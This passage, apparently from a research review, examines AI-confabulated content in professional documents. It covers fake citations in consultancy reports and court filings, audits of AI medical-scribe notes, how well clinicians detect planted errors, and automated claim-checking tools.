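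People who write rubrics for reports could borrow the distinction between a field that is hard to fill in and one that is absent from the source. They would list the questions the source cannot answer along with the facts the report must contain, and give points for saying plainly that the answer isn't there. The credit has to be limited to those questions. If a model writes "the file does not show" about interest cover when the figure is on the page, it has left out something it could have found. Giving points for every admission of ignorance would train models to write that sentence too often.

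## What exposed cases and audits have found in professional documents

Like the credit memo with its invented survey, many real documents cite sources nobody can find, including some that consultancies, prosecutors and scientists have put their names to. These cases prove that confabulations get past professional review, but they can't show how often. In an audit, someone checks a known number of documents and can calculate a rate, though the rate depends heavily on how they count.

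### How the known cases came to light

In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian business paid a partial refund for a report on the country's welfare system. The report contained three fabricated citations and an invented quotation from a judge, according to the business magazine Raconteur. A month later a Canadian news outlet, The Independent, reported at least four nonexistent citations in a C$1.6 million health staffing plan that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

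GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked a 2025 EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty programmes and found that 16 of its 27 citations pointed to sources that don't exist. Another four "may not exist online", though those sources could still exist offline. GPTZero also estimated a 72% chance that AI had written the whole text. The company benefits from stories like this, which is a bigger concern for the 72% estimate because it comes from GPTZero's own software, whereas anyone can repeat the search for the 16 sources. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) also reports a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common.

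In the legal cases, opponents did much of the checking. *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, an English High Court judgment of 29 October 2026, concerned a boy whom the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had decided to charge over an alleged offence when he was 11. In April a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case, and her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal judgment, *R v J*, three times. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers found the false citation after the CPS disclosed the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

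The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". They still dismissed the boy's challenge because the error did not affect the outcome, as EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) also reports. The evidence that AI produced the citation is weaker than the evidence that the case doesn't exist. It rests on a report in the Guardian. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search.

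The CPS had apologised earlier in the year for a similar error, citing two nonexistent authorities when it opposed the appeals of two people facing extradition to Romania. A junior barrister copied both into a second document, and nobody noticed them when the court considered whether the appeals could go ahead. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the barrister eventually raised questions internally, shortly before the appellants did. In its written argument for the hearing, the CPS no longer relied on the two authorities but didn't disclose that they were false.

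The CPS told the court that AI was the likely source of the citations to non-existent cases, but that the critical failure was human because the lawyer who reviewed the document had not checked it properly. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS then reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer and found no concerns. Because the number of cases checked is known, the review can give an error rate, which the exposed case alone cannot. However, it covers only one lawyer, and the CPS carried it out on its own staff.

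### The database of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the fullest public list of such incidents. He began it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database had listed 1,455 in mid-May and 2,184 on 10 October. About two thirds of the October total (1,492) came from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill, but Charlotin warns that his coverage is best there because American court records are easier to obtain.

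*Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, followed the usual pattern. Two attorneys used ChatGPT for research in a personal injury claim against an airline and submitted at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the attorneys stood by them and supplied what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the attorneys and their firm, largely because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

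Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion and says that the full set of fake citations in court filings must be larger. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), also includes suspected and disputed incidents. The two totals therefore cover different kinds of cases, even for the same country.

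Most of the people in these lists are not lawyers. Lee provisionally classes 64% of his 100 entries as people without a lawyer, a category that also includes lawyers representing themselves, and 18% as lawyers and law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. People without lawyers also accounted for most of the United States cases in Charlotin's database by October 2025, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. These figures don't show that lawyers check their work better, because nobody knows how many filings each group drafted with AI. Lee explicitly rejects that kind of inference for the same reason.

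The same gap makes the trend hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he may be right, but the count would also fall if lawyers caught more fake citations before filing, or if judges stopped remarking on them because they were no longer surprising. Decisions may also take time to reach the database, in which case the counts for the latest quarters will rise. Charlotin says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

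### Why exposed cases are mostly about citations

A citation is the easiest part of a document to check. The source either exists or doesn't, and an opposing lawyer, a journalist or a rival company can look it up without the client's file or any expertise in the subject. But to challenge a memo's claim that price rises drove a company's growth, someone would need the company's sales records and a reason to ask for them.

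This skews the public record. Suppose a set of briefs contains 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 real cases that the briefs misdescribe. If opponents notice half of the invented cases but only one in twenty of the misdescribed ones, 500 inventions and 50 misdescriptions become public. A reader would conclude that invention is ten times as common, although the two are equally common. The numbers are hypothetical, but a bias in this direction seems hard to avoid. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* is consistent with it. The entry lists seven misrepresented authorities alongside ten fabricated ones, and the court might never have examined the seven if the fabricated ones hadn't made it suspicious.

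Confidentiality also biases which cases are exposed. Opponents read court filings and the public can read government reports, but few outsiders see a bank's credit memos or a hospital's discharge notes. Few invented facts have been exposed in credit memos, but this is almost no evidence of how often they occur.

### Invented references in research papers

Research papers are public and list their references in a standard form, so researchers can check the references in bulk and calculate how often they are fabricated. According to Raconteur, a study in *The Lancet* found that the frequency of AI-hallucinated citations in biomedical papers rose 12-fold between 2023 and early 2026, when 56.9 of every 10,000 papers, or about one in 176, contained fabricated references. A second study found that 2% of all citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network, a repository of research papers,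 were hallucinated. It counted 146,932 hallucinated citations in major repositories in 2025.

The 0.57% and 2% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of citations. If every paper had 40 references and one citation in 50 were fake, the share of papers with at least one fake could range from 2%, if a few papers' entire reference lists were fake, to 80%, if no paper contained more than one. If the fakes were distributed at random, the share would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

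Even the lowest of those figures is more than three times the biomedical one. Some of the difference may be real, since authors can post to a repository without the editing that a medical journal provides. The teams may also have differed in how they decided that a reference was fake rather than misspelt or obscure. The percentages alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

Both studies also measure only whether a source exists. A real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support would pass, though it would mislead a trusting reader just as much. Some legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, which should make invented cases rarer. Even so, a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

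### A census of three medical scribes

The most detailed audit of a professional document is *One note in three* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues, whose severity scale appears above. They examined notes that three unnamed commercial AI scribes wrote for the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were British primary-care recordings with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were American outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two notes for each consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes.

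To search for errors, a language model (Claude Opus 5) first read every note 12 times. Eleven readings each targeted one known type of failure, and the twelfth covered anything else. The model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Then Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, each read the full note and transcript with instructions to reject every proposed error they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 errors remained, about one in ten of those pursued.

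The 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Given the number of consultations, the margin of error gives a range of 27.0% to 35.6%. Some findings repeat the same error, and a rough grouping leaves about 265 distinct errors.

The clearest inventions are physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Two of the three products recorded them, and the surviving findings of this type come from ten consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash, so the next doctor to read it would assume that someone had examined the patient.

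Other notes filled gaps in the recording with specific details. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Fox and colleagues point out that a later doctor might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A third note replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

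Some errors presented a plan as something already done. A doctor said that the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded the tracing as done in the clinic that day. The transfer-call summaries had the same kind of error. It is easy to miss because only the verb differs from what the doctor said.

The 31.3% includes errors other than confabulation, since it counts a note that left out a diagnosis the same as one that invented an examination. The researchers classified 33.5% of the findings as wrong statements, 29.3% as additions and 23.1% as omissions, and the rest were misplaced or unclassified.

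The products also worked without a patient record. In a hospital, the record would often supply the patient's name, sex and the date of the visit, so the scribe would have less to invent. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. That seems fairer than the higher figure only if a clinic's scribe is connected to its records.

### How far to trust the census

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. This agreement is weaker support than it first appears, because the researchers had mixed in 13 proposed errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine failures. Between them, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

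There are two ways to read that result. The models may have followed a strict standard and thrown out many real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low. Or clinicians who are asked to check a flagged error may tend to agree with it, in which case their support for the accepted findings means less than it seems to. Fox and colleagues say openly that their design can't tell these apart. (The 13 rejected items also came from those that the models had rated highly important, so they don't show that most of the thousands of rejected candidates were real.)

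The lead author works for Composo, which sells evaluation of AI systems and so has a commercial interest in findings that scribes fail often and that the failures are hard to measure. But the census tests none of Composo's own products, and the researchers have released all 618 findings with their evidence, the instructions they gave the models, and the model versions, so readers can repeat the count. Most of the audits they cite don't allow this.

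The headline figure of 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations. At least one finding survived in 43.4% of the notes from the British recordings and 28.3% of those from the American ones. For the consultations that the researchers wrote, the figures were 18.3% where they had planted details that scribes tend to mishandle and 13.5% where they had not. The 31.3% is therefore not an estimate of the rate in any particular clinic.

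### What other audits of clinical notes count

Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors examine 12,999 sentences from notes written by a language model. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of those sentences. The notes also omitted material from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Fox and colleagues, who report these figures, call the study the largest sentence-level audit of such notes and point out that its authors have ties to a vendor.

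The figure of 1.47% appears to make the census look alarmist, but most of the contrast could come from the unit. If each sentence of a 25-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in the note would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ = 0.31

or 31%. The near-perfect match with the census is an accident of the length chosen. With ten sentences the result is 14%, and with 50 it is 52%. Errors also tend to gather in the same notes, which lowers the share of notes affected. Still, a vendor could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of 1.5% for a product whose notes contain a hallucination nearly a third of the time. The doctor who has to sign the note needs the second figure.

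Other companies that make scribes have published audits of their own products. In one, Palm and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same encounters. The physicians' rate suggests that much of the 31% reflects a strict definition of hallucination rather than a fault specific to the software. Each note received a single yes-or-no mark for hallucination, so one trivial addition counted as much as an invented diagnosis.

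In another vendor's audit, Bergman and colleagues (2026) compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, and clinicians working without software found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed errors or the software may have flagged trivial ones, and Bergman and colleagues treat the two figures as bounds. In a trial by Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Their most common concern was accidental omission, which they reported in 18% of the notes.

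| Audit | Unit | What counts as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Note | Any important error or omission that survives an attempt to reject it | 31.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in a note | Hallucination | 1.47% |
| Palm and colleagues | Note | Hallucination, as one yes-or-no mark | 31% (physicians' notes: 20%) |
| Bergman and colleagues | Note | Error, as judged by software or by clinicians | 24.4% or 6.2% |
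| Taylor and colleagues | Note | Accidental omission, as judged by the note's own physician | 18% |
| *Lancet* study | Research paper | At least one fabricated reference | 0.57% |
| Repository study | Citation | Hallucinated citation | 2% |

The figures in this table can't be used to rank software or professions by accuracy. For example, only one of the two 31% figures includes omissions.

The choice of denominator can also make audits appear to disagree about omissions. In several earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in the census. This share depends on how many other errors the auditor counts, so an auditor who is strict about invented details will report a lower share of omissions without having missed any. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues reported.

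### How the instructions change the rate

Fox and colleagues tested how much their result depended on the standard they had set. They had the same model review the 1,295 proposed errors in a fifth of the notes again, using the same evidence and settings but different instructions. When they told the model to reject every proposed error it defensibly could, it confirmed 9.3% of them, or about 120. Under a lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0%, or more than 1,000.

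The results also depended on the choice of model. Under the strict instruction, 27.8% of the sampled notes would have had a confirmed failure with Claude Opus 5 as the only reviewer, and 54.8% with GPT-5.5. Adding GPT-5.5 as a second reviewer alongside Claude, with a third model to break ties, raised Claude's figure by only one percentage point, so a panel of models may be little more balanced than its harshest member. Across all the standards the researchers tried, the share of sampled notes with at least one failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

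Much of this range probably reflects disagreement over whether an unstated inference is a confabulation. In a study by Vachhani and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues also describe, relabelling clinically reasonable inferences as supported changed the share of flagged material in the same notes by a factor of nearly four. Two hospitals could therefore publish very different error rates for the same software if one treats "hepatic encephalopathy" as a sensible summary and the other treats it as an invention.

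Whether a detail counts as unsupported also depends on which sources the grader may consult. If a patient's name is inaudible on the recording, a name in the note is unsupported by the transcript but may be supported by the patient's record. One patient said a pain had "started yesterday", and the note gave a calendar date in August 2026. A scribe in a working clinic knows the date of the visit and can convert "yesterday" correctly, but the transcript doesn't contain that date.

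Doctors' own notes are the clearest example of why rates from different studies should not be compared directly. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy in all 98 of the clinician-written notes they checked. The rate for software-written notes in the census was 31.3%, and the consultations in both studies came from the same two public collections. But the check of doctors' notes had no second stage in which other models tried to reject each finding. Most of the difference could therefore come from the two methods of counting, so the comparison can't show whether doctors' notes are less accurate than the software's.

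Using one method for every product only partly solves the problem of comparing them. In the census, 21.3% of the notes from Scribe A had a surviving failure, compared with 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. The researchers declined to rank the products, partly because Scribe A received written transcripts while the other two listened to audio. Under the lenient instruction, Scribe A still had the smallest share of confirmed errors, but the gap between the products shrank from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold. Scribes B and C also swapped places, so a hospital choosing between those two would first have to decide which errors matter to it.

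## How reliably people detect unsupported statements

The audits of clinical notes count only the errors that a doctor or program noticed. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need to know where the errors are before the review starts.

### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington a set of 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians could edit a draft or send it as it was. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening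 complication, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed the error in each of four faulty drafts. The average physician missed the errors in two thirds of the drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must therefore have edited each draft without correcting the error.

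In their paper on omissions, Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both factual errors and omissions. Omissions ought to be harder to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that a reader can point to a false statement and delete it, but has to reconstruct the visit from memory to notice a missing one. In this experiment, though, the physicians had little to remember because they had the patient's message in front of them. Four errors are also too few to compare the types precisely.

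Catching the four errors mostly took medical knowledge, and none of them was an invented source or patient fact. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how carefully busy professionals read a draft than of how well they detect confabulation.

### Other tests with known errors

Detection rates were higher in some other tests, partly because those tests measured different things. Fox and colleagues collect several of the published figures. In MEDEC, a test built from clinical notes, some with errors inserted, two physicians judged whether each note contained an error. One was right 81% of the time and the other 69%. These figures include sound notes correctly judged to be free of errors. If half the notes were sound, a physician with 69% accuracy could have caught 38% of the faulty notes with no false alarms, or all of them while wrongly flagging 62% of the sound ones.

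Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 radiologists could spot missing words in reports when the surrounding text showed that something was missing. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. This is easier than noticing that a report never mentions a finding. In *CARE* (2026), discussed below, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, and Fox and colleagues consider even that figure optimistic.

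*RadMatch* (2026) comes closest to testing how well people detect invented statements. Four board-certified radiologists annotated radiology reports into which the researchers had inserted errors. Two of them read each report, without knowing how many errors it contained. On reports with five to seven inserted errors, they logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading, or 60% to 84% of the number inserted. Some of the errors they logged may not have been the inserted ones, so the true detection rate could be lower. They rarely raised false alarms, logging three errors, none of them significant, in 32 readings of reports with no inserted errors.

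The radiologists probably did better than Biro's physicians partly because finding errors was their only task, while the physicians were trying to answer patients. The texts and errors also differed, so the two studies can't show how much the task mattered. People who sign off reports at work are usually more like the physicians, because they have other work to do besides finding errors. All these readers were clinicians, so their results are only a rough guide to how often a lawyer would catch an invented case or a credit analyst would catch an unsupported explanation.

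### What reviewers agree about

Human judgement is still the usual standard for deciding whether a statement is a hallucination, but researchers often report too little for readers to tell how reliable that judgement was. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published at major language-technology conferences and in two journals between 2019 and 2024.

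- 27 reported no measure of agreement between annotators.
- 5 gave no definition of hallucination.
- 11 left it unclear which source the annotators checked the text against.
- 12 did not say who the annotators were.

Of the 37 evaluations that reported agreement, 20 had high agreement by the survey's thresholds and only two had low agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers leave out poor results, partly because peer reviewers may hold them against a paper. If so, the published figures make annotators look more consistent than they are. Annotators also often had little guidance. Guidelines appeared in 46 evaluations, but only six gave examples. One evaluation's top mark for hallucination required "no stuff that is not factual".

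Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, separate questions of fact from questions on which experts can reasonably differ. If two reviewers disagree about whether a clinical note includes the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made a mistake. Whether the note is complete enough is a matter of judgement, and a disagreement about it can be worth recording.

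Deciding whether a cited source supports an inference takes much more judgement than checking whether the source exists. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts but showed only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist the researchers treated as correct.

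Fox and colleagues describe another study, in which ten clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but less affected when nearly all the answers are the same.

These two results are worse than they may look, because the urologists and the ten clinicians were judging flags already in front of them, so overlooking errors explains much less of their disagreement. When people search a text for errors, much of their disagreement can come from overlooking some. If two reviewers each independently catch a third of the errors, only about one error in nine will be caught by both, even if they would agree about every error once someone pointed it out.

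Reviewers can also agree that a text is faulty but have different reasons for thinking so. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, in a study of answers written for patients, clinicians and an automated judge rarely named the same omission even when both considered an answer incomplete.

People also disagree about how important an error is. *RadMatch* inserted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, because an extra finding in a radiology report is often harmless. The share was 83% in reports with one or two inserted errors and 65% in those with five to seven. The radiologists may have taken each error more seriously when a report contained many, or the inserted errors may have differed.

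The severity scale of Fox and colleagues seems to help people as well as models. The outside clinician and a physician who co-wrote the study both graded findings with it, and 25 of their 32 grades matched the existing ones. This doesn't show how well the two would have agreed with each other, because they graded different findings.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Readers cannot detect some errors without the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), clinicians rated summaries with the full record available. One AI summary said that a doctor had decided to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". A rater checked the record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well. Nobody had yet repeated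 the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. The dose increase was real but the reason was invented, as with the price rises in the credit memo, and nothing in the summary's wording would have made a reader suspicious.

Unsupported statements are also harder to identify when the source is incomplete. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians classified 79 answers to questions about patient records. An automated judge agreed with their majority view on 89% of reasoning errors but only 73% of hallucinations. The paper attributes the lower agreement to truncated records, since a physician who sees only part of a record can't always tell whether a model invented a fact or reasoned badly from a real one. That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't check whether agreement improved when the physicians had complete records.

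Having the source helps only if people have time to read it. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a record of ten patient contacts before summarising it. A standard British GP appointment lasts ten minutes, so a doctor who read the whole record to check a summary would have less than three minutes left for the patient. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. These figures show why people would skip the check, though neither study measured how many more errors people miss when they hurry.

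The evidence on length is also indirect. A longer source takes longer to read, and a summary of it can omit more. Reading times in the study by Shemtob and colleagues ranged from under a minute and a half to 20 minutes, even though each record covered ten contacts. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to plant the same error in short and long versions of a report.

Lack of expertise only partly explains why people miss errors. Biro's physicians were qualified to catch every error, but most of them missed the majority. Among Shen's radiologists, the best reader caught more than twice as many gaps as the worst. In the mental-health study by Hussain and colleagues, licensed professionals matched the reference labels less well than members of the public did. Catching some errors does require expertise, because a reader who doesn't know the signs of ketoacidosis can't notice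 that a reply fails to address them. But expertise doesn't ensure that people check, and equally qualified reviewers can differ greatly in how carefully they do it.

Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to notice by removing a warning sign. Camathias, Papp and colleagues (2026), in *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, had three orthopaedic specialists listen to 20 consultations and then rate two summaries of each, one by the treating surgeon and one by ChatGPT. Both sets averaged 4.7 out of 6 for writing style, but the surgeon's descriptions of accidents averaged 5.6 and ChatGPT's 4.7. A reader without the recording could not have inferred this difference in accuracy from the writing style.

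*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than Biro's physicians achieved. Misheard words may be easier to find because they often produce sentences that make no sense. But the two kinds of review also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Trust in the system is the explanation for missed errors with the most direct evidence. Medical Economics reports that after the task, 90% of the physicians in Biro's study said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Yet all but one of the physicians had sent at least one faulty reply. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but they had no comparison group to test this. Other possible causes they mention are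 fatigue and the habit of accepting a plausible diagnosis without considering others.

In a study of mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. The radiologists were reading images, not checking prose, but the result shows that a wrong suggestion can mislead people who are able to judge the evidence themselves. If people trust reports in the same way, more accurate software could make each remaining error more likely to go unnoticed.

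### Flags, second readers and other aids

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that marks sentences for a reviewer to check. It puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that seem important but missing from the summary. A language model scores each sentence five times, and the software flags those whose average score crosses a threshold.

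The threshold for red flags comes from a set of documents with known errors. The software chooses the threshold that produces the fewest flags while satisfying

(m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of documents, m is the number in which at least one hallucinated sentence goes unflagged, and α is the risk the hospital will accept. With 100 documents and a risk of 15%, m can be at most 14. If future documents resemble these, the average chance that a document contains an unflagged hallucination stays within 15%. This protection is only as good as the error labels, which came mainly from another language model. On 46 documents that clinicians had labelled themselves, the software flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated.

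The clinicians' preliminary test, which included 75 reviews, measured how well they found omissions. Without flags, they found 50.4% of omissions. With flags, they found 60.3%, and the reviews took no longer. Coverage with flags was 79.0%, but that figure appears to count any omission that either the software or the clinician identified. If so, nearly one in five omissions was flagged but not recorded by the clinician. The clinicians may have overlooked those flags or considered the missing material unimportant. Either way, the rise from 50.4% to 60.3% is the better estimate of how much the flags improved the clinicians' own review.

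Flags also save less effort on long documents. For one hospital's discharge summaries, the software marked an average of 236 of about 359 source sentences as possible omissions, so a doctor who checks them all reads most of the source. For shorter radiology reports, it marked about a quarter of the source.

A second reader would help, but probably less than people expect. Only 5 of Biro's 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error. If a clinic had picked two of the 20 at random and used their separate reviews, the chance that at least one would have caught it is

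1 − (15/20 × 14/19) = 0.45

or 45%. At most seven physicians caught any one of the errors, and for an error that seven caught the chance is 59%. In practice the second reader often knows that a colleague has already approved the document, which may make the second reading less careful. The Chief Crown Prosecutor who confirmed a decision based on a nonexistent case was a second reader too.

Combining several reviewers' judgements does make labels more consistent. Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, had three cognitive science students label 608 answers from a small language model. One student's labels had a reliability of 0.605 on the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of k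 raters from the reliability r of one:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three raters this gives 0.821, the figure Česnik and colleagues report for the averaged labels. The calculation treats disagreement as random noise that averages out, so it can't correct for an error that all three students miss for the same reason, such as a false claim that sounds plausible to anyone without specialist knowledge.

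### When human labels are the standard

Researchers usually test an automated grader by comparing its flags with labels from human reviewers. If the reviewers missed many errors, the grader's correct flags on those errors count as false positives.

Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 30 of them unsupported. Human reviewers catch ten of the 30, about the same rate as Biro's physicians, and flag no supported claims. One automated grader finds all 30, and another finds only the same ten as the reviewers.

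| Measure | Finds all 30 | Finds the reviewers' 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent false alarms | 20 | 0 |
| Apparent precision | 33% | 100% |
| Apparent recall | 100% | 100% |
| Real recall | 100% | 33% |

The second grader looks perfect by these labels, and the first looks unreliable. A developer who used them to choose between the graders would pick the second, which misses two thirds of the errors. The figures are invented, but a gap of this size is realistic. In the five-country comparison by Bergman and colleagues, the automated reviewer found errors in about four times as many AI notes as the clinicians did. Even if it flagged every note that the clinicians did, about three quarters of its flags would count as false alarms when judged against theirs, whether or not the errors were real.

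High overall agreement can hide the opposite problem, as it did for GPT-5 in the study by Hussain and colleagues. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. One judge misses all five, while another catches them but wrongly flags five safe notes, yet both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes.

When people recheck the grader's extra flags, they can find errors they missed the first time. But they may also agree with a flag too readily, as the clinicians who checked the census of AI scribes may have done. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reviewers, without knowing the grader's verdict, also check a random sample of unflagged cases and of cases where the grader and the first reviewers agreed. This can reveal errors that both the grader and the first reviewers missed.

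More checking can settle whether a note includes an emergency instruction, but it may not settle whether an inference is reasonable. For questions of judgement, Abou Mrad and colleagues would ask whether the automated grader falls within the range of expert opinion. The automated reviewer in the study of ten clinicians passed that test. But agreement among the clinicians was only 0.24, so the range was wide enough that a fairly poor grader might also have passed.

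## Checking a report claim by claim

Reviewers miss errors partly because comparing every statement with its source takes more time than they have. Software can do this for all 200 sentences of a long report, and many automated checkers now do. They split the report into separate claims, search for evidence about each one, and assess whether the evidence supports it.

### How the method works

Suppose the credit memo had put three of its statements in one sentence: "Its revenue rose 15%, driven by price rises, though it lost 9% of its customers." A typical checker takes six steps to check it.

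1. Split the text into claims. A language model turns the sentence into "its revenue rose 15%", "price rises drove the growth" and "it lost 9% of its customers".
2. Make each claim understandable on its own. "It" becomes the company's name, and each figure gets the year it refers to.
3. Discard anything uncheckable, such as headings, questions and openly labelled opinions.
4. Find evidence. The program searches the company's file, the cited papers or the web for relevant passages.
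5. Judge support. A language model compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole report.

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. It split machine-written biographies into atomic facts (single-point statements) and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. In 2024, SAFE replaced Wikipedia with web search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) describes how SAFE's model writes a series of five search queries for each claim, collects the short snippets that Google returns, and then reaches a verdict. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracted only verifiable claims, since most long answers mix facts with advice and opinion.

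Fan and colleagues built a successor to SAFE for questions about law, medicine and research that the model must answer with citations. Their checker opens the sources, including PDFs, instead of relying on snippets, and it keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has done five rounds. It checks separately whether the cited work exists and whether that work supports the claim, and a claim must pass both checks.

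Other checkers compare a text with a record that the user supplies. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's notes. It splits both into simple statements, then retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes for each statement in the summary. It labels each summary statement "supported", "not supported" (the notes contradict it or back only part of it) or "not addressed".

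In one example, the program found 27 of a summary's 30 claims supported. Two of the failed claims were that the patient had vomited and that he had a history of cardiomyopathy (heart muscle disease). The notes mentioned neither, although the program labelled only the vomiting "not addressed". The third was that doctors had given him a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, when they had done so for a procedure. A clinician found the same kind of error, a real event given the wrong reason, in the summary of a patient's diabetes treatment.

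*CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses four grades: strong support, weak support, no support and contradiction. The claim "The patient has diabetes" gets weak support if the record shows long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, but no diagnosis. That grade suits inferences because readers can see that the record points to the conclusion without stating it.

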